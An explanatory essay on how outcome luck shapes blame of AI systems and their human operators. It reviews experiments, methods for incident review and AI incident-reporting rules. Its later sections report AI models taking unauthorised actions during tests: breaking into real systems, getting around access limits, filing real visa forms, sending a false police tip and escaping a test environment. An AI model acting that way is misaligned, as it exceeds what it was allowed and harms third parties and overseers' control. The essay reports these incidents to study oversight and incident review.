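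Her other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they stalled the plane. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Elish argues that, under this rule, the pilot was the only part of the system that could have malfunctioned.

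Operators don't always become crumple zones. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer instead of the technicians. Elish attributes this to the technicians' inability to see the malfunction and to the timing of the news, which came almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects crumple zones mainly in the first days after a highly publicised accident, before anyone knows much about the causes.

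Elish's evidence consists of accidents, so it can't show how much the bad outcome contributed to the blame. The natural comparison would be flights on which the sensors froze and the crew recovered. The title of an earlier paper by Elish and Tim Hwang, *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, is a prediction about both good and bad outcomes. Longin and colleagues' results fit the first half, since the assistant got at least as much credit as the driver for a safe outcome. They don't support the second half as a claim about luck, because the driver's rating was no higher after a crash.

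Experiments more clearly support the idea that people hold the nearest human responsible without checking how much control that person had. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two experiments with 780 participants in which an AI system wrongly gives a patient low priority and the patient then dies. Participants rated a nurse about equally responsible whether the nurse had to authorise each decision or only watched and stepped in when necessary. They held the nurse far less responsible (d above 1.39) when the nurse had no part in the decisions. The AI system's responsibility rating was the same in all three arrangements.

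The second experiment varied whether the system satisfied two conditions for meaningful human control. It had to respond to the reasons that the people involved would consider decisive, and somebody had to understand its abilities and limits. When the system failed these conditions, participants held the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it more responsible, but they didn't hold the nurse any less responsible, which is close to what Elish describes.

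Working with an AI may also make a person seem more responsible than working with a colleague. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies about mistakes in a bank's lending team, such as rejecting applicants unfairly. The stories did not reveal which member of the team was at fault. On a 100-point scale, participants held the human 7 to 14 points more responsible when the other member was an AI instead of a person, even when they imagined being that human. The researchers found that people saw the AI as less autonomous, which accounted for at least part of the difference. The researchers did not preregister the studies.

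One of these studies also compared a serious wrong, irresponsible lending, with a minor filing error. The human who worked with an AI received a responsibility score of 66 for the lending and 65 for the filing error. The two cases involve different acts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of luck, but it gives no sign that a worse result by itself puts more responsibility on the human.

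In three studies with 1,153 participants, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023, *Blaming Humans and Machines*) found that people blamed users and designers more when an algorithm's decision seemed more harmful, but blamed the AI system little or no more. Whether they blamed the system depended mainly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine. These studies varied how harmful a decision seemed, not how the same decision turned out. If the same pattern held for luck, the overdose would increase the pharmacy operator's blame and leave the agent's about the same. Longin and colleagues found the reverse for responsibility, where the outcome changed the assistant's rating but not the driver's.

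### Delegating to a machine as a shield

Elish's argument suggests that people who work with machines should fear being blamed. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, found signs of the opposite in an experiment with real money. Each of 149 participants at a German university solved ten visual puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would decide another participant's bonus. The agent was a person for some participants and an algorithm for others. The researchers programmed the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The other participant got the bonus only if one answer, drawn at random from the ten, was correct.

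Participants could raise or lower the pay of the person who had made this choice for them by up to 40 units, with ten units worth one euro. They set an amount for each possible case before they knew which one applied. The table gives the average amounts, all positive.

| Whose answers counted | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers, when the alternative was a person | 20.3 | 7.3 |
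| Another person's answers | 20.9 | 8.3 |
| Own answers, when the alternative was an algorithm | 23.8 | 8.5 |
| An algorithm's answers | 27.0 | 13.0 |

After a failure, people who had relied on the algorithm received 4.4 units (about 44 cents) more than people who had relied on themselves (p = .041). People who had relied on another person received only 1.0 unit more than those who had relied on themselves (p = .559). Feier and colleagues concluded that delegating to a machine can help people avoid punishment, although the benefit in this experiment was a larger reward.

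The evidence that machines give special protection is weaker than these two p-values suggest. The claim depends on the difference between 4.4 and 1.0, which has a p-value of about .2 when calculated from the published figures. After a success, participants also gave 3.2 units more for relying on the algorithm (p = .106), so they may have liked that choice a little better whatever the outcome.

This experiment comes close to testing outcome luck. People who delegated controlled neither the agent's answers nor the draw, yet they received 13 or 14 units more after a success than after a failure. The difference was about as large when the agent was an algorithm as when it was a person. Participants set the amounts for success and failure side by side, which usually reduces outcome effects, but they still gave more for success. However, they may not have been assigning blame, since someone who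 gains a bonus may want to share it out of gratitude.

The crumple zone and the shield can both exist because a person may get less blame for using a machine than for doing the task alone (the shield) and still get more than the machine (the crumple zone). Longin and colleagues found that after a crash, the active assistant lowered the driver's responsibility by 28 points but left it well above the assistant's own. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick's *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* also found that people blamed drivers and soldiers who acted themselves more than those who left the task to an autonomous machine.

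How much the person hands over to the AI also seems to matter. The nurse escaped most of the responsibility only when the AI system worked without any human involvement. The pharmacy operator read and approved the agent's request, so these results suggest that staff would blame the operator less than someone who installed the update alone, but would still blame them somewhat.

If machines do protect people from punishment, some may start using them for that reason. Feier and colleagues found no clear sign of this. In their study, 56% of participants delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People mostly delegated when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles. Feier and colleagues warn that this could change once companies and other decision-makers learn that they may be punished less for a machine's failure than for their own.

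## Are AI systems and operators blamed for accidents they could not avoid?

In the pharmacy case, the operator accepted a known risk. Suppose instead that the update was safe and urgent, but a power surge corrupted a dosing record while the agent was installing the update. Or suppose the agent detected a problem and warned the operator two seconds before the damage, too late for anyone to react. The Control Principle implies that the agent doesn't deserve blame for the surge, nor the operator for failing to act on the warning. These are extreme cases of bad luck, in which the agent or operator did nothing wrong or had no real chance to prevent the harm.

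Researchers have studied unavoidable accidents mainly with cars. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined crash reports for cars that can drive themselves without human help in certain areas. They found that these cars were unlikely to be the striking vehicle or the main contributor to a crash. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile that were serious enough to report to the police than human drivers in the same areas and years, and they ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often.

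Nearly all the experiments below measure how much people blame a machine or a person for an accident that was largely outside its or their control, and whether they blame the machine more. These experiments describe only accidents, with no harmless version for comparison, so they don't measure how the outcome affects blame.

### Harder situations, less blame

In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) tested whether people excuse a driver who faces a hard situation. In their first study, 198 participants each read six stories in which a driver's mistake causes a crash. Each participant read about either human or machine drivers, and about either simple or complex situations. The second study, in which 317 participants each read five stories, added novel situations, which a driver would rarely have met before, such as having to cross the centre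 line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle.

People assigned much less blame for mistakes in difficult situations. In the second study, the average blame rating on a 100-point scale was 73 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. The published averages and standard deviations give an effect size (d) of about 1.6 for the difference between simple and complex situations.

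Participants also blamed machine drivers more than human drivers in both studies, but this effect was much smaller than the effect of the situation. The published test statistics imply that the situation explained about 28% of the variation in blame in the second study, while the kind of driver explained about 2% (a d of roughly 0.3). In simple situations, that study's evidence for a gap between machine and human drivers was inconclusive, so it only partly supports the claim that people blame automated cars more "regardless" of difficulty.

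Franklin and colleagues found that participants blamed a machine driver more than a human driver in both complex and novel situations. The researchers had reason to expect this in complex situations, because software reacts and calculates quickly. In novel situations, people might have blamed the machine less, because software copes badly with the unfamiliar. Participants also rated the same situations as more difficult when a machine was driving, and more strongly expected the machine to make a mistake. If difficulty is an excuse, they should have blamed the machine less.

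Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard of driving even while thinking machines are worse drivers. Their evidence is slight. Participants who trusted automated cars more also blamed them more, but trust explained less than 3% of the variation in blame.

### Crashes that somebody else caused

Every driver in those stories made a mistake, so some blame was reasonable. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a crash that another road user sets off. On a cold and windy day, a supermarket's driver, or its fully automated vehicle, swerves to avoid a vehicle that suddenly changes lanes, then loses control and kills a pedestrian on the pavement. In China, 259 people each read one version and rated blame from 1 to 10. The researchers also gave the story to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, two of OpenAI's language models from 2023, in 117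 separate chats per version for each model.

| Who judged | Blame for the human driver | Blame for the automated vehicle and its maker | Gap | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.24 | 6.73 | 1.49 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 | 3.80 | 6.72 | 2.92 | 3.05 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.35 | 6.38 | 1.03 | 1.31 |

People rated even the human driver near the middle of the scale, although another vehicle had caused the emergency. Some may have thought that a good driver would have swerved without losing control. People blamed the machine more, but one group judged "the driver" while the other judged the automated driving system together with its manufacturer. Part of the gap may therefore be blame for the company, which can be at fault for selling a vehicle that skids off the road in an emergency and can pay for the damage.

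The language models' bias is far larger than people's when measured by d, mostly because a model gives much the same answer in every chat, and d is large when ratings vary little. In points on the scale, GPT-4's gap was about twice the human one and GPT-3.5's was smaller. GPT-4 blamed the machine almost exactly as much as people did, and differed from them mainly by being more lenient towards the human driver.

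In two further studies, the models' responses only partly matched people's. In one, Chu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to repeat an experiment by Liu and Du (2022) on a fatal crash in a car whose driver shares control with an automated system. Chinese participants had blamed the system and its maker slightly more than the driver (d = 0.27). GPT-4's responses showed the same pattern with a larger effect (d = 0.99), while GPT-3.5's showed no significant difference.

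The other study used four of Hidalgo and colleagues' accidents, in which a pedestrian or a dog runs into the road or a tree falls. GPT-4 rated the driverless car's action as more harmful and less morally right than the human driver's, as Americans had. Americans had also rated the car's action as more intentional and the car as more responsible, but GPT-4 tended to rate the car's action as less intentional, and it rated the car as less responsible when a tree fell.

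Chu and colleagues concluded that people and models may reach similar verdicts in different ways. The researchers wrote the supermarket story themselves, so the models can't have copied published answers to it, though they may have picked up a general attitude to driverless cars from their training text. Both models are several generations old, and newer ones may judge differently. Until someone tests the newer ones, it would be unwise to treat a language model as a neutral judge of accidents involving other machines.

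The supermarket story also weakens Liu and Du's explanation of the human results, which is that crashes caused by machines provoke stronger negative feelings and these raise blame. Chu and colleagues' participants felt almost equally bad about both crashes, at 7.38 for the machine and 7.43 for the human, yet blamed the machine more.

### Imagining how the crash could have been avoided

Another explanation is based on counterfactual thinking, which means imagining how events could have gone differently. *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, a paper about political hostility, reviews the general research on how people imagine that a bad outcome might have been avoided. People blame someone more when they can easily imagine that person acting differently and when doing so would have made the harm much less likely. They tend to imagine changes to what a person chose to do and to anything abnormal about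 the situation.

Most people still find a car without a human driver abnormal, so they readily imagine a human driving instead. De Freitas and colleagues studied how this affects liability when an automated car is in an accident that was not its fault. According to PAVE's *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, which summarises their findings, people notice that the human occupant was not in control and imagine the occupant driving. They conclude that the occupant would have prevented the accident or reacted better, even though the occupant did nothing to cause it. It then seems to them that the technology stopped the occupant from acting in their own interests, so they hold the company behind the automated car more liable than they would hold either the driver or the manufacturer of an ordinary car.

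This mechanism explains how people can blame a blameless car without believing that it made a mistake. It also depends on people overestimating how well humans drive. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, attributes some of the resistance to driverless cars to the illusion that we are all above-average drivers. Someone under that illusion will readily imagine that a human would have stopped in time, but might not ask how many crashes the human would have had on other days.

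De Freitas and colleagues found that people who distrust automated cars are more likely to respond this way. That seems to contradict Franklin and colleagues, whose more trusting participants blamed the machine more. Both results could be true if people who trust a car are more disappointed when it makes a mistake, while people who distrust it are quicker to suspect it when someone else made the mistake. But Franklin and colleagues' result may be a fluke, since the evidence for it is weak (p = .046).

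The imagined occupant can't be the whole explanation. Chu and colleagues' story mentions no occupant in the supermarket's vehicle, though readers could have imagined a delivery driver at the wheel. In *Humans, machines, and double standards*, Mayer, Buchner and Bell (2023) describe a case that is harder to explain this way. They told 360 people that a crash was unavoidable because the vehicle could neither brake nor swerve out of danger. The driver or automated car could only hit an obstacle, killing the person inside, or hit one, two or five pedestrians. Participants rated each action from 1 (very reprehensible) to 6 (very justifiable).

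Participants found the human's action more justifiable than the same action by the car, regardless of who died. No driver could have escaped the crash in this story, so the difference can't come from a belief that a human would have avoided it. But participants were judging a choice about who should die, and many people dislike leaving such a choice to a machine. The result may not apply well to ordinary crashes, where nobody makes that choice.

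In a second experiment, Mayer and colleagues gave the car a name, Alina, and described it as having thoughts and feelings, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Joo found that human-like details made people blame an AI system more. The results are compatible because Joo asked how much the AI was to blame for a harm, while Mayer and colleagues asked how justifiable an action was. People may hold a human-like machine more responsible for what it does and also allow it more of the excuses they allow a person.

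### Comparing the car with a perfect machine

People can also compare an automated car with a better machine. Marchant and Bazzi (2020) point out that automated cars can avoid more collisions than human drivers can, so one could argue that they should have avoided almost any crash, even one that someone else caused. On this argument, each improvement in the technology makes a crash harder to excuse. For example, an automated car with sensors on every side would be at fault for failing to dodge a car running a red light, even though a human driver who failed to do so would be unlucky.

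In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, the engineer Philip Koopman warns against disregarding a crash when judging a car's record because the car was not at fault. A robotaxi that brakes harder than people expect could repeatedly cause other drivers to run into it, and each of those drivers might be legally to blame. Koopman also objects to letting companies decide who was at fault using data they keep to themselves.

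"Not at fault" can describe a crash that nobody could have prevented or one that a better-designed car would have avoided. Criticizing the design is fair only in the second case. A single crash rarely shows which kind it was, but crash rates can help. If other drivers were hitting Waymo's cars because the cars braked oddly, those cars should be hit from behind more often than human-driven cars. Teoh and colleagues found that they were hit from behind 40% less often. This result applies only to the cars studied, and it doesn't show that every such crash was unavoidable.

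An experiment registered by Cho and colleagues (2025), *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, separates ability from bad luck more directly. Cho and colleagues asked 6,200 South Koreans to act as judges in cases of night-time collisions. Some automated cars had an advanced safety device, such as an infrared camera, that could have prevented the accident. The cars were also either better than a human at predicting and avoiding accidents or only as good. Participants who blame the car more only when it could have prevented the collision are applying a demanding but reasonable standard, while those who blame it more than a human driver even when it could not are penalising it for being a machine. The other party is never more at fault than the car in these stories, so the experiment doesn't cover a car that did nothing wrong.

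### Drivers who had no time to take over

In a partially automated car, the software steers and brakes while the driver watches and must be ready to take over. Supervising is hard because people's attention drifts when they have little to do, and they need time to work out what is happening before they can react. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether the public takes these difficulties into account.

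Each of 250 participants received one of five versions of a story about a self-driving car. The car has driven itself successfully for a long time when it encounters an unknown situation and prompts the driver to take over immediately. The driver does not, and the car crashes. Depending on the version, the driver was paying full attention, choosing a podcast, thinking about dinner, reading news articles or daydreaming about a holiday. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how aware the driver was, how able the driver was to take control, and how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were.

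Participants rated distracted drivers 31 points less aware than attentive ones, and the researchers' model implies that they also saw them as about 23 points less able to take control. Yet a driver's perceived ability had no detectable effect on responsibility. Participants rated distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible than attentive ones, whether the drivers had chosen the distraction or their minds had wandered. They rated the car 65 points less responsible than the driver and the manufacturer 56 points less, and they didn't shift responsibility to either when the driver was less able to act.

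There is a good reason not to excuse drivers who read the news instead of watching the road. They caused their own inability to react, much as a drunk driver does. This reason is less convincing for drivers whose minds wandered, since Beckers and colleagues cite research showing that monotonous supervision makes minds wander. Participants treated both kinds of driver alike.

The attentive driver is the better test of bad luck, because that driver did what the job required. Participants held this driver, too, far more responsible than the car or its manufacturer. But the story didn't say that a takeover was impossible, so they may have thought an alert person could have managed it. Beckers and colleagues also asked about responsibility in a broad sense that included legal duties and roles, so a high rating might mean only that taking over was the driver's job, as manufacturers' terms of use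 require.

Their result fits Awad and colleagues' findings on crashes that a human and a car both fail to prevent, and Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. It also shows that people may not reduce a driver's blame even when they know the driver was poorly placed to act.

### People with no control at all

In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles*, 396 participants read about cars hitting pedestrians. They gave little blame to users of fully automated cars, who had no driving controls, and heavily blamed manufacturers and the government. The study also varied the severity of the crash. The government received more blame for severe crashes, but severity did not change how blame varied with the type of vehicle.

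Zhai's *Not in Control, but Liable* reports seven experiments with 2,668 participants, who held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible for accidents than taxi passengers, although neither could control the vehicle. Participants expected the occupants to foresee what using a driverless car might lead to, but didn't think they had more control than taxi passengers. Blaming occupants for choosing a driverless car would be fair if that choice were more dangerous, but Teoh and colleagues' figures suggest that someone who chooses a Waymo car has usually chosen a safer way to travel.

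People judge supervisors of other machines in a similar way. Dawtry and Callan (2024), in *Hazardous machinery*, gave 145 people short accounts of accidents without telling them whether anybody had made a mistake. In one, a metal rod that a machine is moving along a production line impales a worker's shoulder. When the machine was called an "autonomous robot", participants blamed it more, by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and credited it with more agency. They blamed the safety manager the same amount either way, so they did not excuse the manager on the grounds that an autonomous machine is harder to control. They had little reason to, because the manager was directly responsible for employees' safety in the story and participants weren't told what the manager could have done.

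*Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, an ethical analysis, argues that the state may condemn someone for failing to prevent an accident only if it could expect that person to foresee the danger and act in time. If people typically lack the attention span and reaction speed to supervise an automated car, convicting someone of inattention would falsely declare them a wrongdoer. Giving an operator a stop button doesn't meet this condition unless people can use it in time. The pharmacy operator who gets two seconds' warning has a duty that nobody could perform. The agent that loses a record to a power surge may be blamed for not foreseeing something that nobody would expect a human technician to foresee.

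## How can an incident review judge the decision apart from its result?

A hospital panel reviewing the pharmacy overdose knows about the overdose before it reads what the operator approved. The experiments on human decision-makers suggest that this knowledge will make the 5% risk look larger and the approval look more careless. The panel can arrange its work so that the result affects its verdict less, and Kneer and Skoczeń tested three ways of doing this.

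### Three remedies for the outcome effect

Kneer and Skoczeń reused the story of Ms Russel, the farmer who skips her flood protection. After applying a remedy, they measured how much the ending still changed the ratings. They repeated every test with a story about John, who tries out a newly repaired car by speeding through an intersection on a usually deserted highway. He either meets nobody or hits another car and injures its driver.

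Asking people to estimate the risk before they learn the outcome was the most obvious remedy, and it helped least. In one experiment, 175 participants estimated the chance of a flood before they learned how the story ended, then answered the same questions again afterwards. The two groups gave similar estimates at first, but their estimates diverged after one group read about the deaths. The effect of the ending on blame was d = 0.56, compared with 0.70 among people who made no early estimate, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. In the story about John, the effect on blame was slightly larger with the early estimate than without it.

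Considering the other possible ending worked better. Of 321 participants, some read a story that described both endings and stated which one had happened, while others read a version with only the actual ending. Seeing both endings reduced the outcome's effect on blame from 0.94 to 0.48 and its effect on punishment from 1.22 to 0.44. The reduction for blame narrowly missed statistical significance in this experiment (p = .066), but it was significant when Kneer and Skoczeń combined the two stories (p = .009).

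In the last test, 169 participants read that Ms Russel's case had come to court, where an expert witness put the chance of a flood that year at 5%. The ending then had almost no effect on how likely they thought the flood had been (d = 0.10). It had no statistically detectable effect on how negligent they thought Ms Russel was (d = 0.28), though a sample of this size would often miss a real effect of 0.28. The ending still affected blame (d = 0.38) and punishment (d = 0.63).

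| Remedy | Story | Effect on blame, without and with the remedy | Effect on punishment, without and with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the risk before learning the ending | Flood | 0.70 → 0.56 | 1.18 → 0.83 |
| | Speeding | 0.52 → 0.68 | 1.45 → 0.91 |
| Consider both endings | Flood | 0.94 → 0.48 | 1.22 → 0.44 |
| | Speeding | 0.52 → not detectable | 1.45 → 0.91 |
| Hear an expert's figure for the risk | Flood | 0.70 → 0.38 | 1.18 → 0.63 |
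| | Speeding | 0.52 → 0.40 | 1.45 → 1.12 |

The expert's figure helps correct hindsight, though more than half of the participants still rated the flood as more likely than 5%. People who agree on the risk may still want a harsher penalty after a death, and a panel that establishes the 5% beyond dispute should expect to want one too. In the harmless version, Ms Russel is in court over a flood that never happened, which may by itself have made her look guiltier and narrowed the gap between the two versions.

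Kneer and Skoczeń recruited their participants online. All were Americans without special training, and they judged only human beings, not AI systems. Professional investigators may do better or worse. In Stuart and Kneer's study, a robot drew less blame after harm. If that finding is right, a panel that goes easier on everyone to correct for the overdose would reduce the agent's blame a second time. Hiding the result or comparing both endings avoids this problem, since neither method requires the panel to know whether the result raises or lowers blame.

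### Four steps for a review panel

The hospital can record the risk estimate when the operator approves the action, before anything goes wrong. The record should contain the agent's request as the operator saw it, the 5% figure, the alternative of waiting for the weekend and the operator's reason for not waiting. Unlike the early estimates in the experiment, which came from the judges, this record shows what the operator knew, so the panel doesn't have to reconstruct it from the memories of people who have since heard about the overdose.

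The agent's recorded 5% may be wrong, and an agent that regularly understates risks will make reckless approvals look reasonable. The hospital can check by comparing the agent's stated risks with how often updates caused damage. If 200 updates each had a stated risk of 5%, about 10 should have damaged records. If 30 did, the agent's figures are too low, and the operators who relied on them have a better excuse than a hospital that never checked.

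The next step is to hide the result from the first reviewer, who reads the record up to the moment of approval and writes down a verdict. In Kneer and Skoczeń's first test, people who had made a fair estimate abandoned it once they knew the result, so the hospital should not let the reviewer revise the verdict after learning it. A second person can compare the verdict with the full facts and explain in writing any departure from it. New evidence about the decision, such as a log showing that the operator never opened the request, would be a good reason to depart from the verdict, but the patient's injury would not.

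Hiding the result is difficult because a reviewer who receives a file from the incident team can guess that something went wrong. The hospital can also send the reviewer files on updates that caused no trouble, so that receiving a file doesn't reveal a bad result. In a small hospital where everybody has heard about the overdose, the reviewer may have to come from elsewhere.

Panel members who already know the result can still ask what the same decision would deserve if it had caused no harm. They should write out the harmless ending in as much detail as the real one. For example, the update finishes at 3 p.m., the records are intact and the operator goes home. If they would then have only had a short conversation with the operator about waiting for weekends to run updates, the case for suspending the operator rests on the overdose. After a near miss, the panel can imagine the harmful ending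 instead. If it would have withdrawn the agent after a death, it has a reason to consider withdrawing it now.

The remaining step is to estimate the probability from logs or repeated runs. Reviewing an AI system differs most from reviewing a person at this step, because nobody can put the operator back in the same situation 100 times. The hospital can install the update on 100 copies of the dosing records and count how many it damages. It can also restore the situation that the agent faced and count how often the agent asks to install the update immediately. The first rate measures how dangerous the action was, and the second measures how inclined the agent is to propose it.

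A small number of test runs can be misleading. If each installation has a 5% risk of failure, 20 test installations will all succeed about 36% of the time. Even 100 successes in a row are compatible with a risk of up to about 3%, and it takes around 300 without a failure to be reasonably confident that the risk is below 1%.

AI companies and government testers already make such measurements. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, so someone who watched a single run would most likely have seen nothing wrong. With only 43 runs, the true rate can be narrowed only to between about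 11% and 35%.

Repeated runs can also show that an apparently good decision may have been luck. In September 2026, Anthropic examined cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. One model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real. When Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from the same point, it continued the attack in most of the reruns, and they concluded that its stopping "may have been a lucky outcome".

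This kind of luck affects what the agent chooses, whereas the luck in the pharmacy case affects what follows from the choice. It makes it harder to decide whether a review should judge the act or the tendency that produced it. With a person, the single act is usually the only evidence, but a panel can rerun an agent to estimate its tendency. The tendency matters more for deciding whether to keep using the agent. An agent that made a safe choice once but would make a dangerous one in most reruns shouldn't get much credit for the safe one.

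Logs need the same scepticism. In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning referred to the internet as a simulation. Its researchers later withdrew that interpretation. They showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its incident on its own, and the copies recognised signs of a real system much more often than the model had during the incident. This is a rare direct test of whether an agent should have noticed something, the central question in negligence. A hospital could test its agent the same way, by showing fresh copies the warning signs without the task the agent was trying to finish.

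These reruns must use the same version of the agent with the same information, and even then the copy may behave differently if it detects a test. Anthropic's researchers are cautious about their own simulated reruns for this reason. The result of the reruns should also appear in the question the panel answers ("Given a 5% chance of damage, was it reasonable to approve the update?"), because many of Kneer and Skoczeń's participants read the expert's figure and then ignored it.

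### The 980 approvals that nobody looks at

These steps help once an event has been chosen for review. Most hospitals and companies choose events because of their results, so outcome luck affects the review before the panel meets.

Suppose a hospital's operators approve 1,000 requests in a year, each with a 2% risk of harm. About 20 will end in harm, and in most years the number will fall between 11 and 29. If the hospital reviews approvals only after harm, it will examine those 20 and none of the other 980. Every approval carried the same risk, so any difference in how the hospital treats the operators in the two groups is a response to luck.

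Reviewing only the harmful cases also reveals little about what caused the harm. Suppose operators were in a hurry in 15 of the 20 harmful cases and 735 of the 980 harmless ones. The share is 75% in both groups, so haste made no difference. Without the harmless cases for comparison, the panel could mistake haste for the cause.

Reviews that start only after a patient is harmed are more likely to miss risky decisions when the harm is rarer. If each approval carries a 0.1% risk of killing a patient, 1,000 approvals in a year will cause one death on average, but there is a 37% chance that they cause none. In that case no review starts, and the hospital may take the year without deaths as proof that its approvals are safe.

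Reviewing all 1,000 approvals in depth would cost too much, but reviewing a random sample avoids most of that cost. If operators skip the risk figure in one approval out of ten, a sample of 50 has a more than 99% chance of including at least one such case. The hospital can also review every approval above a chosen level of stated risk, whatever the outcome. It would still review every injury, because it owes patients an explanation and a severe result may reveal a risk that nobody had estimated.

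When software keeps full logs, reviewers can look at far more than a sample. After finding the first break-ins, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts of its models' work. Automated checks narrowed these to 9.2 million, which a Claude model then reviewed. The wider search found the known incidents again, including one that an earlier, narrower search had missed, and no others as severe. This kind of review can examine what a model did whether or not anyone was hurt, though its quality depends on the model that does the reading.

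An incident review that relies on harm also depends on someone noticing it. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), two of the organisations affected by the July incidents had not detected the activity themselves.

### A case with almost no harm

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which its Claude models submitted forms on real websites when they should not have, got around limits on access to data, or ran commands on a server by exploiting a flaw. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and said the cases had "minimal real-world impact."

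*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to complete a practice version of a government form but found the real one on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that a model used a website to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them almost three months later.

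A review triggered only by harm would have examined neither case, because the police had no victim, no wasted investigation and no complaint. Yet a false tip that got through could have sent detectives after an innocent person or given a grieving family false hope.

When an incident causes no harm, a reviewer has to find out whether the risk was low from the start or the incident was a near miss. If the spam filter catches nearly every automated message, it kept the tip's risk low, but if it lets half of them through, the tip was a near miss. The visa applications were incomplete, which suggests that officials would probably not have acted on them. In both cases the model did something nobody had authorised, so its behaviour could still be serious even if the risk of harm was low. Anthropic reported the impact and the behaviour separately, although it judged both to be less serious than in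 the earlier break-ins.

The government's reaction was out of proportion to the damage. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, responded by requiring companies to disclose and remedy incidents involving their models. Officials can evidently take a harmless event seriously once they know about it, but they knew about this one because the company told them.

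### When the law requires a report

Most rules that require AI companies to report incidents depend heavily on whether harm occurred. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report such incidents since August 2025.

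California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that results in death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer would have to report this fourth kind even if nobody was harmed. The usual deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days.

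New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Its definition of these incidents closely follows California's.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Harm or risk? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Death, serious damage or disruption, or a breach of rights law | Mostly harm | In force |
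| California SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception by a model | Mostly harm | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Mostly harm | Starts in January 2027 |
| White House demand | Incidents involving a company's models | Either | Announced in October 2026 |
| Aviation, serious incidents | Circumstances in which an accident was highly probable | Risk | Long established |
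| US aviation, voluntary reports | Anything that a pilot or controller considers unsafe | Risk | Running since 1976 |

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. That is unsurprising, because the threshold is defined mainly by death and injury. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but the EU rules don't require an independent outside investigation. GovAI adds that the public learned of recent incidents through researchers, government testers, the companies whose systems the agents breached and the AI companies' own disclosures.

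The White House demand covers more events, but it is unclear how binding it is. Aydogan (2026), summarizing the Axios report in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, writes that the task force called disclosure a national security obligation but named no penalties for companies that don't comply. A few days later, federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

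Aviation has had much longer to work on this. International rules require investigators to look into serious incidents, including events where an accident was highly probable but didn't happen. They investigate a near collision between two aircraft even if everyone lands safely. In the United States, pilots and controllers can also report lesser problems confidentially to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator.

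There is a reasonable case for harm triggers. An injury is fairly easy to establish, while "high risk" depends on an estimate, and the company making the estimate may prefer a low one. A broad risk trigger could also send a regulator too many trivial reports. Aviation rules avoid part of this problem by listing specific events that must be reported, such as a near collision or a fire in flight, so nobody has to agree on a probability first. AI rules could do the same for events such as an agent acting on a real system that its operators had placed off limits. The visa applications would then have been reportable whether or not an official had processed them.

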